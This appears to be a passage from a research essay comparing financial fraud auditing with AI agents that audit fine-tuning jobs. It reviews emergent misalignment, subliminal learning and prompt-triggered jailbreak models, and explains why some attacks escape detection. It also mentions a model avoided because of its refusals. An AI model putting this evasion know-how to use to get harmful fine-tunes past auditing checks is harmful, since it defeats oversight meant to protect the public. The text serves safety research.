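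Souly and colleagues tested only a few fairly simple behaviours, and the proportion of bad data can matter for others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect advice in a training dataset, and found that whether the model became broadly harmful depended on the fraction that was incorrect. They also made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then fully suppressed the misalignment with only 200 benign examples.

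An auditor can't declare any fixed number or percentage of harmful examples immaterial, because materiality depends on the data's effect on the model, which the auditor can't work out by counting examples. In early research on fine-tuning services, ten harmful examples were enough to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the number varies with the model and the behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that small amounts of training data can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is benign.

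### Emergent misalignment

Reading every training example works best when the harmful ones look harmful. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first reported this in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When asked about subjects other than programming, the model sometimes recommended violence or argued for eradicating humanity.

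Wang and colleagues showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers to them. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

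*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the share of misaligned answers from the open model Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0% to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Such percentages are hard to compare between experiments because, as Domingues and colleagues point out, they depend on the test questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned.

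Domingues and colleagues used a single procedure to test eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained on the same prompts with acceptable answers, and these controls produced almost no misalignment. This means the content of the answers caused the misalignment, not the subject or the act of fine-tuning. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could also misbehave in different ways, so a single overall rate can fail to show what has changed.

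A financial auditor who finds a false invoice knows roughly what it does to the accounts. An agent that finds wrong advice about brake pads in training data has to realise that the advice could also change how the model answers questions about money or power. The agent might reasonably conclude instead that the developer was careless and that only answers about cars would be affected. Subtle errors are harder to notice, yet Wang and colleagues found that they caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

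Some datasets contain even less for an auditor to notice. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which training on aesthetic preferences, or on facts that together implied a certain persona, produced emergent misalignment. Each example was innocuous, so an auditor who judged the examples one by one could correctly pass each one and still approve a harmful dataset.

Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so far. Some think the training strengthens a malicious persona the model already contains, while others think the model responds to the intent or context implied by the data. Wang and colleagues support the persona explanation. Inside GPT-4o, they found a feature associated with toxic characters that was active in every misaligned model they examined, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. The feature sometimes revealed a problem before their tests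 of the model's answers did. An auditor with white-box access could look for such a feature without first identifying the harmful examples, although a feature that works for GPT-4o may not work for another model.

These experiments may exaggerate the danger from ordinary customers. Most of the incorrect advice came from models that researchers had told to write it. When Wang and colleagues trained on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

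### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is a harder case because a model can learn something that has no visible connection to its training data. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats and have it generate sequences of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number or a separator and fine-tune a second model, the student, on what remains. The student sometimes acquires the teacher's trait.

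Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced this with animal preferences, using 10,000 examples per dataset. In one of their stronger results, a model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" before fine-tuning and 50.4% afterwards. The training data never mentioned wolves, so checking more sequences would not have found a reference to one.

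The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains only a small add-on. It mostly faded when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing. With the prompt removed, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. An auditor who tested the model under a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore also miss the trait.

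Subliminal learning can pass on a harmless trait, such as a love of wolves, but Egler and colleagues used it to pass on misalignment, and their agent detected that model least often. They consider this attack less likely in practice because a developer may need a misaligned teacher with the same architecture as the student. Providers still can't assume that their services are immune, because earlier researchers reliably produced subliminal learning through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose enough about its training method for outsiders to check whether the LoRA explanation applies there.

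### When more reading stops helping

An agent that reads all the data won't miss anything because of sampling, but it is still limited by its ability to work out what the data will do to the model. The auditors in Luippold's study faced the same limit, even with every account available to them. They had figures from earlier years that showed what was normal, whereas an agent reading number sequences has no such guide to their effect.

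Researchers are looking for other ways to connect data with behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether insecure-code examples and the harmful answers of a model trained on them push the weights in similar directions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examines how well a model's internal response to a prompt before fine-tuning predicts its alignment afterwards. If these methods work, they could reveal a connection that the text doesn't show.

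Researchers could test the claim that coverage gives way to interpretation with two kinds of harmful dataset. The first would hide ten openly harmful examples among 990 innocent ones. In the second, every example would look innocent, as in subliminal learning. Each harmful dataset would have a benign twin with the same prompts and ordinary answers. The twins are important because the few times Egler and colleagues' agent flagged the subliminal model, it often did so because of the prompts' wording. Flagging a benign twin for the same wording would count as a false alarm.

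The agent would then audit each job after reading a random 2%, 20% or 100% of the examples, with the same tools for questioning the models each time. For the first kind of dataset, the chance of reading at least one harmful example would be 18%, 89% and 100% respectively. At a fixed false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate should rise steeply for the first kind as the agent reads more examples, but stay low and nearly flat for the second.

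In a further set of audits, the experimenter would keep coverage at 100% but tell the agent which unrelated behaviour to test, for both the harmful models and their benign twins. If interpretation is what limits detection, detection of the second kind should now rise, even though the agent has no more data to read. If detection rose equally steeply with coverage for both kinds in the earlier audits, the prediction would be wrong, and providers could improve audits simply by having the agent read more data.

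## Rare fraud, false alarms and the auditor's threshold

An auditor who finds something odd in a company's accounts has to decide whether to treat it as possible fraud. Most oddities have innocent explanations, so an auditor who pursues every one will suspect many honest managers, but waiting for overwhelming evidence will let frauds through. The best threshold for suspicion depends on how common fraud is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Auditors have to learn where to set it even though they hardly ever see a confirmed fraud in their careers.

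### Partners who rarely meet a fraud

The 2023 figures from Dyck and colleagues imply that in any year about 0.8% of large US companies were committing a fraud that an auditor would help expose. At that rate, a partner who audited five such companies a year for 24 years would complete 120 audits, of which about one, on average, would involve such a fraud.

Auditors also get lopsided feedback. When a partner misses a fraud that nobody else finds, the company looks honest and trusting it looks like good judgement, whereas suspecting an honest company immediately leads to extra work and awkward meetings.

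In *Detecting Deception*, Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001) asked 24 partners from international accounting firms to review four cases, each describing a real company that had committed fraud. The partners didn't know about the fraud. Many missed it, while a few consistently detected it. Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), summarizing the study in *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, report that fewer than half detected the fraud.

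Johnson and colleagues think the successful partners had learned from deception in everyday life, because they had seen too few frauds at work to learn from those. When these partners noticed an inconsistency, they considered what the managers wanted and what the managers could have done to get it. Simon's 2008 dissertation, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors’ Identification*, gives an example in which a company greatly raises its customers' credit limits but doesn't increase the amount it sets aside for unpaid bills. An auditor who remembers that the managers want another year of rising profits will see that they may be selling to customers who can't pay and hiding the expected losses. Otherwise, the auditor might take the unchanged amount for an outdated estimate.

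On this account, the other partners failed because they lacked some of the accounting knowledge needed to apply such reasoning. To test this, Johnson and colleagues wrote a computer model that reasoned about managers' goals, and it detected the frauds. They then gave the model each partner's errors, and the altered versions matched 84 of the 96 judgements (24 partners on four cases). This is weaker support than it sounds, because they took the errors from the same judgements the model was meant to reproduce.

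Simon's experiment is a more independent test. Auditors whom Simon prompted to connect warning signs with managers' goals identified more of the risks relevant to the actual fraud, without listing more risks overall. The prompt therefore made them more accurate, not just more suspicious. The 2001 study can't separate accuracy from suspicion because all four companies were fraudulent, so a partner who distrusted everybody would have had a perfect score.

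### Experienced auditors and honest companies

Hobson and colleagues recruited 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience, most of them current or retired partners or directors. Each auditor judged four companies drawn from a pool of five fraudulent and five honest ones, which gave 124 judgements. The researchers dropped three of these judgements because the auditor already knew about the company's problems.

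For each company, the auditors received the financial statements and an excerpt from a conference call in which the chief executive answered analysts' questions. The financial statements alone were little help, because the researchers had matched the two groups of companies on a score that estimates misstatement risk from published figures. Half the auditors also received a short instruction explaining that people feel uncomfortable when they knowingly say something untrue, and that this discomfort can help reveal deception.

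| | Fraudulent companies judged correctly | Honest companies judged correctly | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 43% | 83% | 17% |
| Instruction | 70% | 72% | 28% |

Without the instruction, auditors did no better than chance at identifying fraudulent companies. The instruction raised their detection rate by 27 percentage points. It may also have increased false alarms, which rose from 17% to 28%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

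The instruction could have made auditors better at telling the companies apart, or simply readier to suspect fraud. Signal detection theory separates these effects. It treats suspicion as a scale on which honest and fraudulent companies form two overlapping bell curves, and assumes that an auditor reports fraud above some threshold. Let $H$ be the detection rate, $F$ the false positive rate, and $z$ the function that converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

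$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Here $d'$ is the distance between the curves, and $c$ is how far the threshold sits above the midpoint between them. The table implies that $d'$ rose from 0.78 to 1.11 and $c$ fell from 0.57 to 0.03. With only about 30 judgements per percentage, the rise in $d'$ could easily be chance. The effect on the threshold is clearer, because the fall in $c$ is about twice its standard error, although that estimate generously treats the judgements as independent.

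Hobson and colleagues rejected this explanation, partly because of which sentences the auditors marked as suspicious. In the fraudulent companies' transcripts, instructed auditors marked 32.4% of the sentences related to the fraud, while auditors without the instruction marked 21.4%. Both groups marked about 15% of the unrelated sentences. This is good evidence that the instruction also made auditors better at telling the two kinds of sentence apart. But the researchers had mostly chosen companies that fitted the theory, with chief executives' voices showing more signs of discomfort at the fraudulent ones. The cue would probably help less with companies picked at random.

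### Learning not to cry wolf

Hobson and colleagues believe that auditors learn over their careers to avoid false accusations. An auditor who suspects a client loses money and reputation, and gets little credit for being right. Auditors therefore learn to overlook warning signs or explain them away, mostly without realising it. Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, says in the University of Illinois' *Paper: Experienced auditors better at fraud detection after a simple cue* that new auditors tend to see fraud where none exists and gradually learn not to "cry wolf".

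People who aren't auditors also tend to believe others. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) cite reviews in which people correctly judged whether a statement was a lie 54% of the time overall, and 61% of the time when the statement was true. If half the statements were true, accuracy on lies was about 47%. This 14-point gap is much smaller than the auditors' 40-point gap, but the tasks were too different for the comparison to prove that auditing careers caused the difference.

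A better test would compare auditors at different stages of their careers on the same companies. Hobson and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with audit students, who identified 50% of fraudulent companies without the instruction and 47% with it. The instruction seems to help only people with some experience. But the paper doesn't give the students' accuracy on honest companies, so we can't tell whether their threshold was lower than the partners'.

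The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers told participants that half the companies in the pool were fraudulent, and real auditors get no such information. When one company in ten is fraudulent, an auditor should want stronger evidence before suspecting fraud, so the detection rate in ordinary work could be well below 43%.

Caution is sensible when fraud is rare, so a high threshold in real audits wouldn't by itself show that auditors had learned a bad habit. In the experiment, however, fraud was common and the auditors had been told the rate. Those without the instruction still judged only 31% of the companies fraudulent. They seem to have carried over their caution from work in which fraud is rare.

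### What a flag is worth

The effect of rarity follows from Bayes' rule. Let $b$ be the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. Out of all cases, a share $bd$ are harmful and flagged, and a share $(1-b)f$ are harmless and flagged. The chance that a flagged case is truly harmful is therefore

$$\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

Among 1,000 companies, 100 of them fraudulent, auditors with the uninstructed group's detection and false positive rates would catch 43 frauds and wrongly suspect 153 honest companies. Auditors with the instructed group's rates would catch 70 and wrongly suspect 252. In both cases only about 22% of the suspicions would be right, so the instruction would help auditors catch more fraud without making their suspicions more reliable.

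The auditing agent has a much lower false positive rate, but harmful jobs may also be much rarer. The table applies the agent's 56.2% detection rate and 1% false positive rate to a provider with 100,000 fine-tuning jobs. It assumes a person spends two hours on each flag at $100 an hour.

| Harmful jobs | Harmful jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Cost of reviewing flags |
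|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5,620 | 900 | 86% | $1.3 million |
| 1 in 100 | 562 | 990 | 36% | $310,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56 | 999 | 5% | $211,000 |

In the test by Egler and colleagues, most audits were of harmful models, and the reported percentages imply that 90 of the 91 flags were right. A much smaller share would be right in service, where harmful models are rarer. Twitchell and Fuller (2019), in *Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems*, warn that lie-detection researchers who ignore the base rate will overestimate how useful a system will be.

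Still, a flag that is right 5% of the time can be worth reviewing. Let $C_f$ be the cost of acting on a false alarm and $C_m$ the cost of releasing a harmful model. If $p$ is the chance that a job is harmful, acting on it is worthwhile when $p\,C_m$ exceeds $(1-p)\,C_f$, or

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If releasing a harmful model is 99 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one, the provider should review any job with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If one job in 1,000 is harmful, the provider would spend about $3,750 on reviews for each harmful job it found, which is cheap if the model could help someone build a weapon. The total of $211,000 for reviews is less than 2% of what 100,000 jobs would bring in at the $120 average price in the 2025 experiment.

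Automatically blocking every flagged job is harder to justify. At that base rate, the provider would turn away 999 honest customers to stop 56 harmful jobs, and would still release the other 44.

The agent's false positive rate is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 0.03% to 5.4%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, this means that anywhere from about 1% to 65% of its flags could be correct.

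No provider appears to have published the share of its fine-tuning jobs that are harmful, or even the share that fail its automatic checks. A provider could try to calculate the base rate from the share of jobs that its own agent flags, $s$, by rearranging the same arithmetic:

$$b = \frac{s - f}{d - f}$$

A provider that flagged 1.055% of its jobs and assumed a false positive rate of exactly 1% would estimate that 0.1% of its jobs were harmful. If the false positive rate were really 0.9%, the estimate should be 0.28%. When harmful jobs are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change the estimate greatly, so the provider has to investigate the flagged jobs to learn much about the harmful ones.

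### Why the agent suspects harmless jobs

Experienced auditors trusted too many fraudulent companies, but the AI agent gave some harmless fine-tuning jobs such high scores that Egler and colleagues needed a cut-off of 9 to keep false positives at 1%.

Some of the high scores were mistakes. The agent often gave a high score to the model trained on questions about proteins and disease because it wrongly concluded that the dataset taught false medical information. Other high scores reflected a real problem. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent or useful.

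Later research suggests that such problems are common. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how often the open model Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests after training on ordinary datasets. The model complied with 0.3% of them after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and with 34% to 59% after training on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers that Egler and colleagues also used for a benign model. The three Alpaca runs differed only in their random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples, so an honest customer could by chance get a much more dangerous model from the same data.

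In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, a model's safety could collapse while its general ability declined only mildly. They think the model still recognises harmful requests but loses the connection between recognising them and refusing. A customer who checks only whether the model does its job well would probably not notice the loss of safety.

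An agent can also raise a false alarm about a harmless change. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested another auditing method three times on 48 clean fine-tuned models, and the method flagged one, two and one of them. Three of the four false alarms came from a single model, which had learned to use the word "record" in almost every answer to one kind of task. The method could not tell this habit from planted bias without knowing what the model was meant to do. Repeating the audit didn't help, because the habit set off the alarm every time.

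Better tools may avoid this second kind of false alarm. *CANARY* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal states. It detected training on harmful medical advice but gave no signal for a benign legal persona or for random text. But neither harmless dataset made the model give harmful answers, so the result doesn't show whether the detector would flag an honest customer's dataset that accidentally weakens refusals.

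### Harmful effect and harmful intent

An honest developer can produce a dangerous model, so a provider has to decide whether its audits should look for harmful effects or harmful intent. The 2025 agent's prompt covered effects, such as how useful the model's harmful answers were and whether the problem spread beyond one subject.

Accidents could easily outnumber attacks. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs come from hostile developers and all of them produce dangerous models. If only 5% of the other 99,000 jobs accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, that adds 4,950 dangerous models. Even if an agent flagged all 5,950 dangerous models and nothing else, a provider that took each flag to mean the developer was hostile would be wrong 83% of the time.

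Financial auditors infer that a misstatement was deliberate from signs such as an altered document or a false explanation. For an agent auditing a fine-tuning job, the equivalent is evidence that the developer tried to hide the harmful behaviour. In one audit of a prompt-based jailbreak, the model gave harmful answers to 31% of requests under the system prompt from its training data and to less than 1% under an ordinary one. An accident is less likely to produce a model that is harmful only under a particular prompt.

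This sign is useful but not decisive, because honest developers also train models with their own system prompts, and accidental damage may be worse under those prompts. Some attacks also need no special prompt. *Deception in evidential reasoning* reports that people make substantial errors, such as neglecting base rates, when they reason about a single source that may be deceiving them. They do better with further reports from independent sources. For a provider, the developer's other jobs and later use of the model might serve as these further reports.

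The provider can use a different threshold for each response. Evidence that a model is dangerous is enough to block it, but closing an account or reporting a customer should require much stronger evidence, because those responses also depend on the customer's intent. Microsoft already treats a failed check on training data as a fault to correct. The customer receives a message that lists the kinds of harm found and asks for a fix, and pays nothing for the failed job. An honest customer can accept such a message more easily than an accusation.

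### Where complaints would move the threshold

Each audit in the 2025 experiment started afresh, so an agent that wrongly suspected one customer was no more reluctant to suspect the next. The agent therefore doesn't learn the caution that Hobson and colleagues describe, but the provider, which chooses the cut-off and hears from customers, still could.

Customers already complain about OpenAI's automatic checks. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a dataset that had previously passed was now failing with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, one customer couldn't train on a public set of political tweets, and another threatened to stop using the service. These are anecdotes, and the update may have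 just fixed a bug. But honest customers have good reason to report false alarms, while a hostile developer won't report that their job got through.

A provider that adjusts its cut-off in response to complaints will therefore probably raise it over time. In the 2025 experiment, raising it by a single point would have removed the only false alarm, but also 80 of the 90 correct flags. The provider's figures might still look better, with fewer complaints and a larger share of flags that are correct. Attacks that produce middling scores, such as subliminal learning, will probably be the first to go undetected. Providers could check for missed attacks by regularly submitting harmful jobs of their own and recording how many the agent flags.

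Pressure could also change the agent's judgement if a provider trained it on reviewers' verdicts. To test this, researchers could train one copy of an agent on verdicts from jobs of which one in 100 is harmful, with a penalty for each false alarm. They would train another copy on a balanced set with equal penalties. They would then give both copies the same new jobs to audit, half of them harmful, and tell both copies that proportion beforehand.

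If agents learn caution as auditors seem to, the first copy should give lower scores and catch fewer harmful jobs at the same cut-off. If detection fell but AUROC did not change, only the agent's threshold would have moved, and the provider could restore detection by lowering the cut-off. If AUROC also fell, the agent would have become worse at telling harmful jobs from harmless ones, and changing the cut-off would not fully fix that. If the two copies scored the jobs alike, the prediction would be wrong, and providers could train agents on false alarms without making them overlook real attacks.

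## Who pays the auditor, and what skepticism costs

An auditor who notices something odd in a company's accounts has several reasons to let it go. The company pays for the audit and can choose another auditor next year. The audit team has limited hours, and most oddities turn out to be harmless. These incentives may explain much of the caution that auditors learn over their careers. A company that runs an auditing agent still has money at stake, even though the agent itself earns no fee and has no career.

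### A client who can leave

Companies hire, pay and sometimes fire their own auditors (*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, MIT Sloan Management Review). *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites two studies showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A critical report is milder than exposing a fraud, and companies change auditors for other reasons too. But the risk of losing a client matters to the partner in charge, whose career may depend on a few clients even if the firm can easily afford the loss.

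Accounting firms have also had other business to protect. By 1999, consulting and other non-audit services made up 66% of the major firms' revenues and 70% of their profits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later banned firms from selling some of these services, though not tax services, to companies they audit. Researchers disagree about whether high consulting fees biased auditors' judgement. Moore and colleagues conceded they had only indirect evidence that auditors do worse audits because clients can hire and fire them.

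### Bias without corruption

A corrupt auditor knows the accounts are wrong and approves them anyway. At Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion, regulators found that Arthur Andersen had conspired to hide accurate figures from the public.

Moore and colleagues think unconscious bias is far more common. People who want a particular conclusion focus on the evidence for it and examine contrary evidence more critically. An auditor who hopes to keep a client may look for an innocent explanation of a warning sign, stop after finding one, and sincerely believe the accounts are fair.

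This bias can grow into corruption. Suppose an auditor accepts a borderline accounting method one year, and the next year the company goes slightly beyond what the rules allow. Objecting now would cast doubt on the earlier decision, so the auditor lets it pass. In the third year the auditor approves something that clearly breaks the rules, and by the fourth is helping to hide it. Moore and colleagues suggest this partly explains why Andersen approved Enron's accounts.

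Penalties deter corruption better than they deter unconscious bias. If a client's future fees are worth $10 million and a cover-up has a one-in-three chance of being discovered, a penalty above $30 million makes honesty the better choice. But an unconsciously biased auditor never makes this calculation, because they don't think they have anything to cover up. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein therefore urged the SEC to eliminate conflicts of interest instead of relying on training or sanctions.

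Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested for bias in 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half were told that they worked for an outside investor. Both groups judged whether the company's accounting complied with the rules, so the right answer didn't depend on the employer. Excluding nine people who later withdrew their responses, auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037).

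The effect is modest, but it came from a brief written description of an imaginary employer. Real fees and a long relationship could have a larger effect. The auditors were also unusually wary, because they had all recently moved from Andersen after its conviction and had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

The auditors may have knowingly played the part they were given, so this result alone doesn't show that their bias was unconscious. In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. They gave a public valuation and then a private one, with a $3 bonus if the private figure was close to that of neutral experts. The private valuations still favoured the side they had advised. This suggests that the advisers believed their own figures, although $3 is a weak incentive to reconsider them.

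### Suspicion that finds nothing

Auditors also face pressure from their own firms. According to *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, a working paper on how firms evaluate their staff, pressure on fees leads to tight time budgets. Firms often absorb the cost of extra hours, so they judge staff partly on whether they finish on time.

Auditors who follow up a suspicion spend extra hours and rarely find anything. The working paper cites a review of 160 sampling tests from 51 audits, in which nearly 60% of the tests found no misstatement. In the paper's own experiment, 26% of the auditors said they had never detected a material misstatement.

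*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) examined how supervisors evaluate a staff member who responds skeptically to inconsistent evidence. The staff member's judgements and actions were the same in every version of the case, but the investigation found a misstatement in some versions and an innocent explanation in others. Supervisors rewarded the staff member for finding a misstatement and gave significantly lower evaluations when the explanation was innocent, according to a summary by IFAC, the international accountants' federation.

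The supervisors judged the decision by its result, which the staff member could not have known in advance. In this and a later study, the penalty remained even when the staff member had gotten a superior's approval before investigating. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues replicated the penalty in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2019) and tried to reduce it, but failed.

Some invented numbers show what this does to a junior auditor. Let $g$ be the gain in the auditor's evaluation from finding a misstatement, $l$ the loss from finding nothing, and $p$ the chance that an oddity is a misstatement. Following it up helps the auditor's career only if

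$$p > \frac{l}{l+g}$$

If an auditor gains two points when a follow-up finds a misstatement and loses one when it doesn't, the auditor should ignore any oddity with less than a one-in-three chance of being a misstatement. Investors would want the auditor to follow up at much lower odds, because they bear the losses from a missed fraud.

Rewarding auditors for fruitless investigations may backfire, though it seems an obvious solution. In the working paper's experiment, 112 audit seniors were told that they had recently followed up a suspicion and found nothing. Half received a good evaluation for this and half a middling one. They then reviewed a company whose sales had grown although other measures, such as its number of customers, had fallen.

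Auditors who got the good evaluation tended to see it as a lucky result unlikely to happen again, which made them less skeptical in the next task. They recognised severe inconsistencies but were no more likely to investigate them than mild ones. They were also less willing to tell their manager about a severe inconsistency. Auditors who had often received such rewards in their real jobs were more motivated to be skeptical, which suggests that rewards work only when staff can rely on them. The published version, whose abstract appears in a release from NC State (2021), reports three experiments and also concludes that rewards can reduce later skepticism.

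### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from outside finance. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Highly polluting factories there had to hire and pay a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

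The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. They chose each of these factories' auditors at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more than the least accurate. The other factories still chose and paid their own auditors.

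Near the end of the second year, the engineers re-checked readings in both groups. The table gives percentages implied by the researchers' estimates.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to re-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference | 28.8% | 5.4% |

Under the old system, auditors reported about 35 violations for every 100 that the re-checks found. Under the new one they reported about 86. The gap between the auditors' reports and the re-checks fell by about 80%.

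Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For one air pollutant under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of re-checked readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at factories assigned to it than at factories that had hired it, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

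More accurate reports also led factories to pollute less. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mostly from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group contributed to the drop in average pollution. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

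The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect. But the researchers did not randomise when it began, so something else that changed at the start of that year could explain the jump.

The experiment is strong evidence that incentives can change auditors' reports, but we can learn little from it about unconscious bias. Factories that chose their own auditor paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably fabricated readings. Many of a financial auditor's judgements are also harder for a second auditor to check than a pollution reading, so re-checking might work less well in financial auditing.

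### Reputation, lawsuits and rotation

An accounting firm also has reasons to be strict. Its opinion is valuable only if investors trust it, and a scandal can destroy even one of the largest firms, as it did Andersen. Shareholders can sue an auditor who misses a fraud. Duflo and colleagues think reputation may be a stronger incentive in markets with only a few large audit firms, and they cite some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat.

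Moore and colleagues doubted in 2006 that these threats are enough. A lawsuit is uncertain and may come years later, whereas an angry client can leave immediately. A 1995 US law also limited accounting firms' liability to their own share of the blame, and SEC sanctions are rare.

Changing auditors regularly might prevent them from growing too close to a client. Several older studies found that auditors became less independent and made worse decisions as the relationship lengthened. Sarbanes-Oxley requires a new lead partner every five years but lets the company keep the same firm. Gujarat's stricter rule barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. False readings were still common, perhaps because the next factory could also choose a lenient auditor. Rotation also means that a new financial auditor has to learn the client's books. Duflo and colleagues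 suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in such cases.

### A provider that audits its own customers

An auditing agent has no client to lose, and no supervisor marks it down for investigating a harmless fine-tuning job. But the provider that runs the agent also sells the fine-tuning. If the provider blocks a job, it may lose the training fee and whatever the customer would have paid to use the model.

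Providers have reasons to be strict as well, because a harmful model could damage their reputation or lead to lawsuits. However, much of the harm would fall on other people. Take the earlier example in which releasing a harmful model is 99 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one, so any job with more than a 1% chance of being harmful deserves a review. If the provider bears only a tenth of the harm but the full cost of reviews, its own threshold is

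$$\frac{1}{1+9.9} \approx 9\%$$

A provider that considered only its own costs would release jobs with a 5% chance of being harmful, although the public would be better off if it reviewed them. The agent could give the same scores whether the provider released these jobs or reviewed them.

Egler and colleagues say a provider can tune the cut-off to its own requirements. The provider also decides how long the agent may investigate, and the researchers think encouraging longer audits might improve detection. But the provider pays for every extra turn, and the agent would use most of those turns on harmless jobs, as in a financial audit with a tight time budget.

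Another choice is which model to use as the agent. Egler and colleagues disclosed that they avoided the more capable Claude Opus 4 because of its refusals. A provider might choose a weaker model to save money, and the public couldn't know unless the provider disclosed it.

An internal safety team can object to such choices, but managers can overrule it. Andersen had a Professional Standards Group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards. Senior leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

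The conflict is worse when the developer pays for an outside audit, because this arrangement failed in Gujarat. A developer could look for an auditing firm whose agent gives low scores, and firms could compete for customers by setting lenient cut-offs.

### Biases of the agent's own

An agent with no financial interest could still be biased. It might lean towards the answer its instructions seem to call for, or judge models related to itself too leniently.

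The 2025 experiment provides little evidence on favouritism because Anthropic made the main auditing agent and OpenAI made all the models it audited. OpenAI's o3 detected slightly fewer of the harmful models than Sonnet 4, but it was also worse at drawing out harmful behaviour, which could explain the difference. The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether the harmful models' answers were harmful, and some of those models were fine-tuned from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o is lenient towards models fine-tuned from it, this check would have understated how harmful they were.

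To test for favouritism, researchers could have agents from two companies, $A$ and $B$, audit fine-tuned models from both. Let $S_{AB}$ be the average risk score that company A's agent gives to company B's models, and define the other averages in the same way. Then

$$\text{favouritism} = (S_{AB} - S_{AA}) + (S_{BA} - S_{BB})$$

A positive result would mean the agents gave relatively low scores to models from their own company. If one agent is stricter with every model, or one company's models are more dangerous, the difference cancels out. The test could miss some favouritism if agents are better at finding faults in models they resemble, since that would raise the scores for their own company's models.

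Researchers could also repeat the experiment with copies of an AI agent in place of the 139 auditors. They would tell some copies that the developer had hired them and others that they worked for a hospital considering the model. Detecting a gap as large as the one between 29% and 21% would take about 450 audits in each group. At $1 an audit, that would cost about $900 if the fine-tuned models already existed.

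### Where the bias should appear

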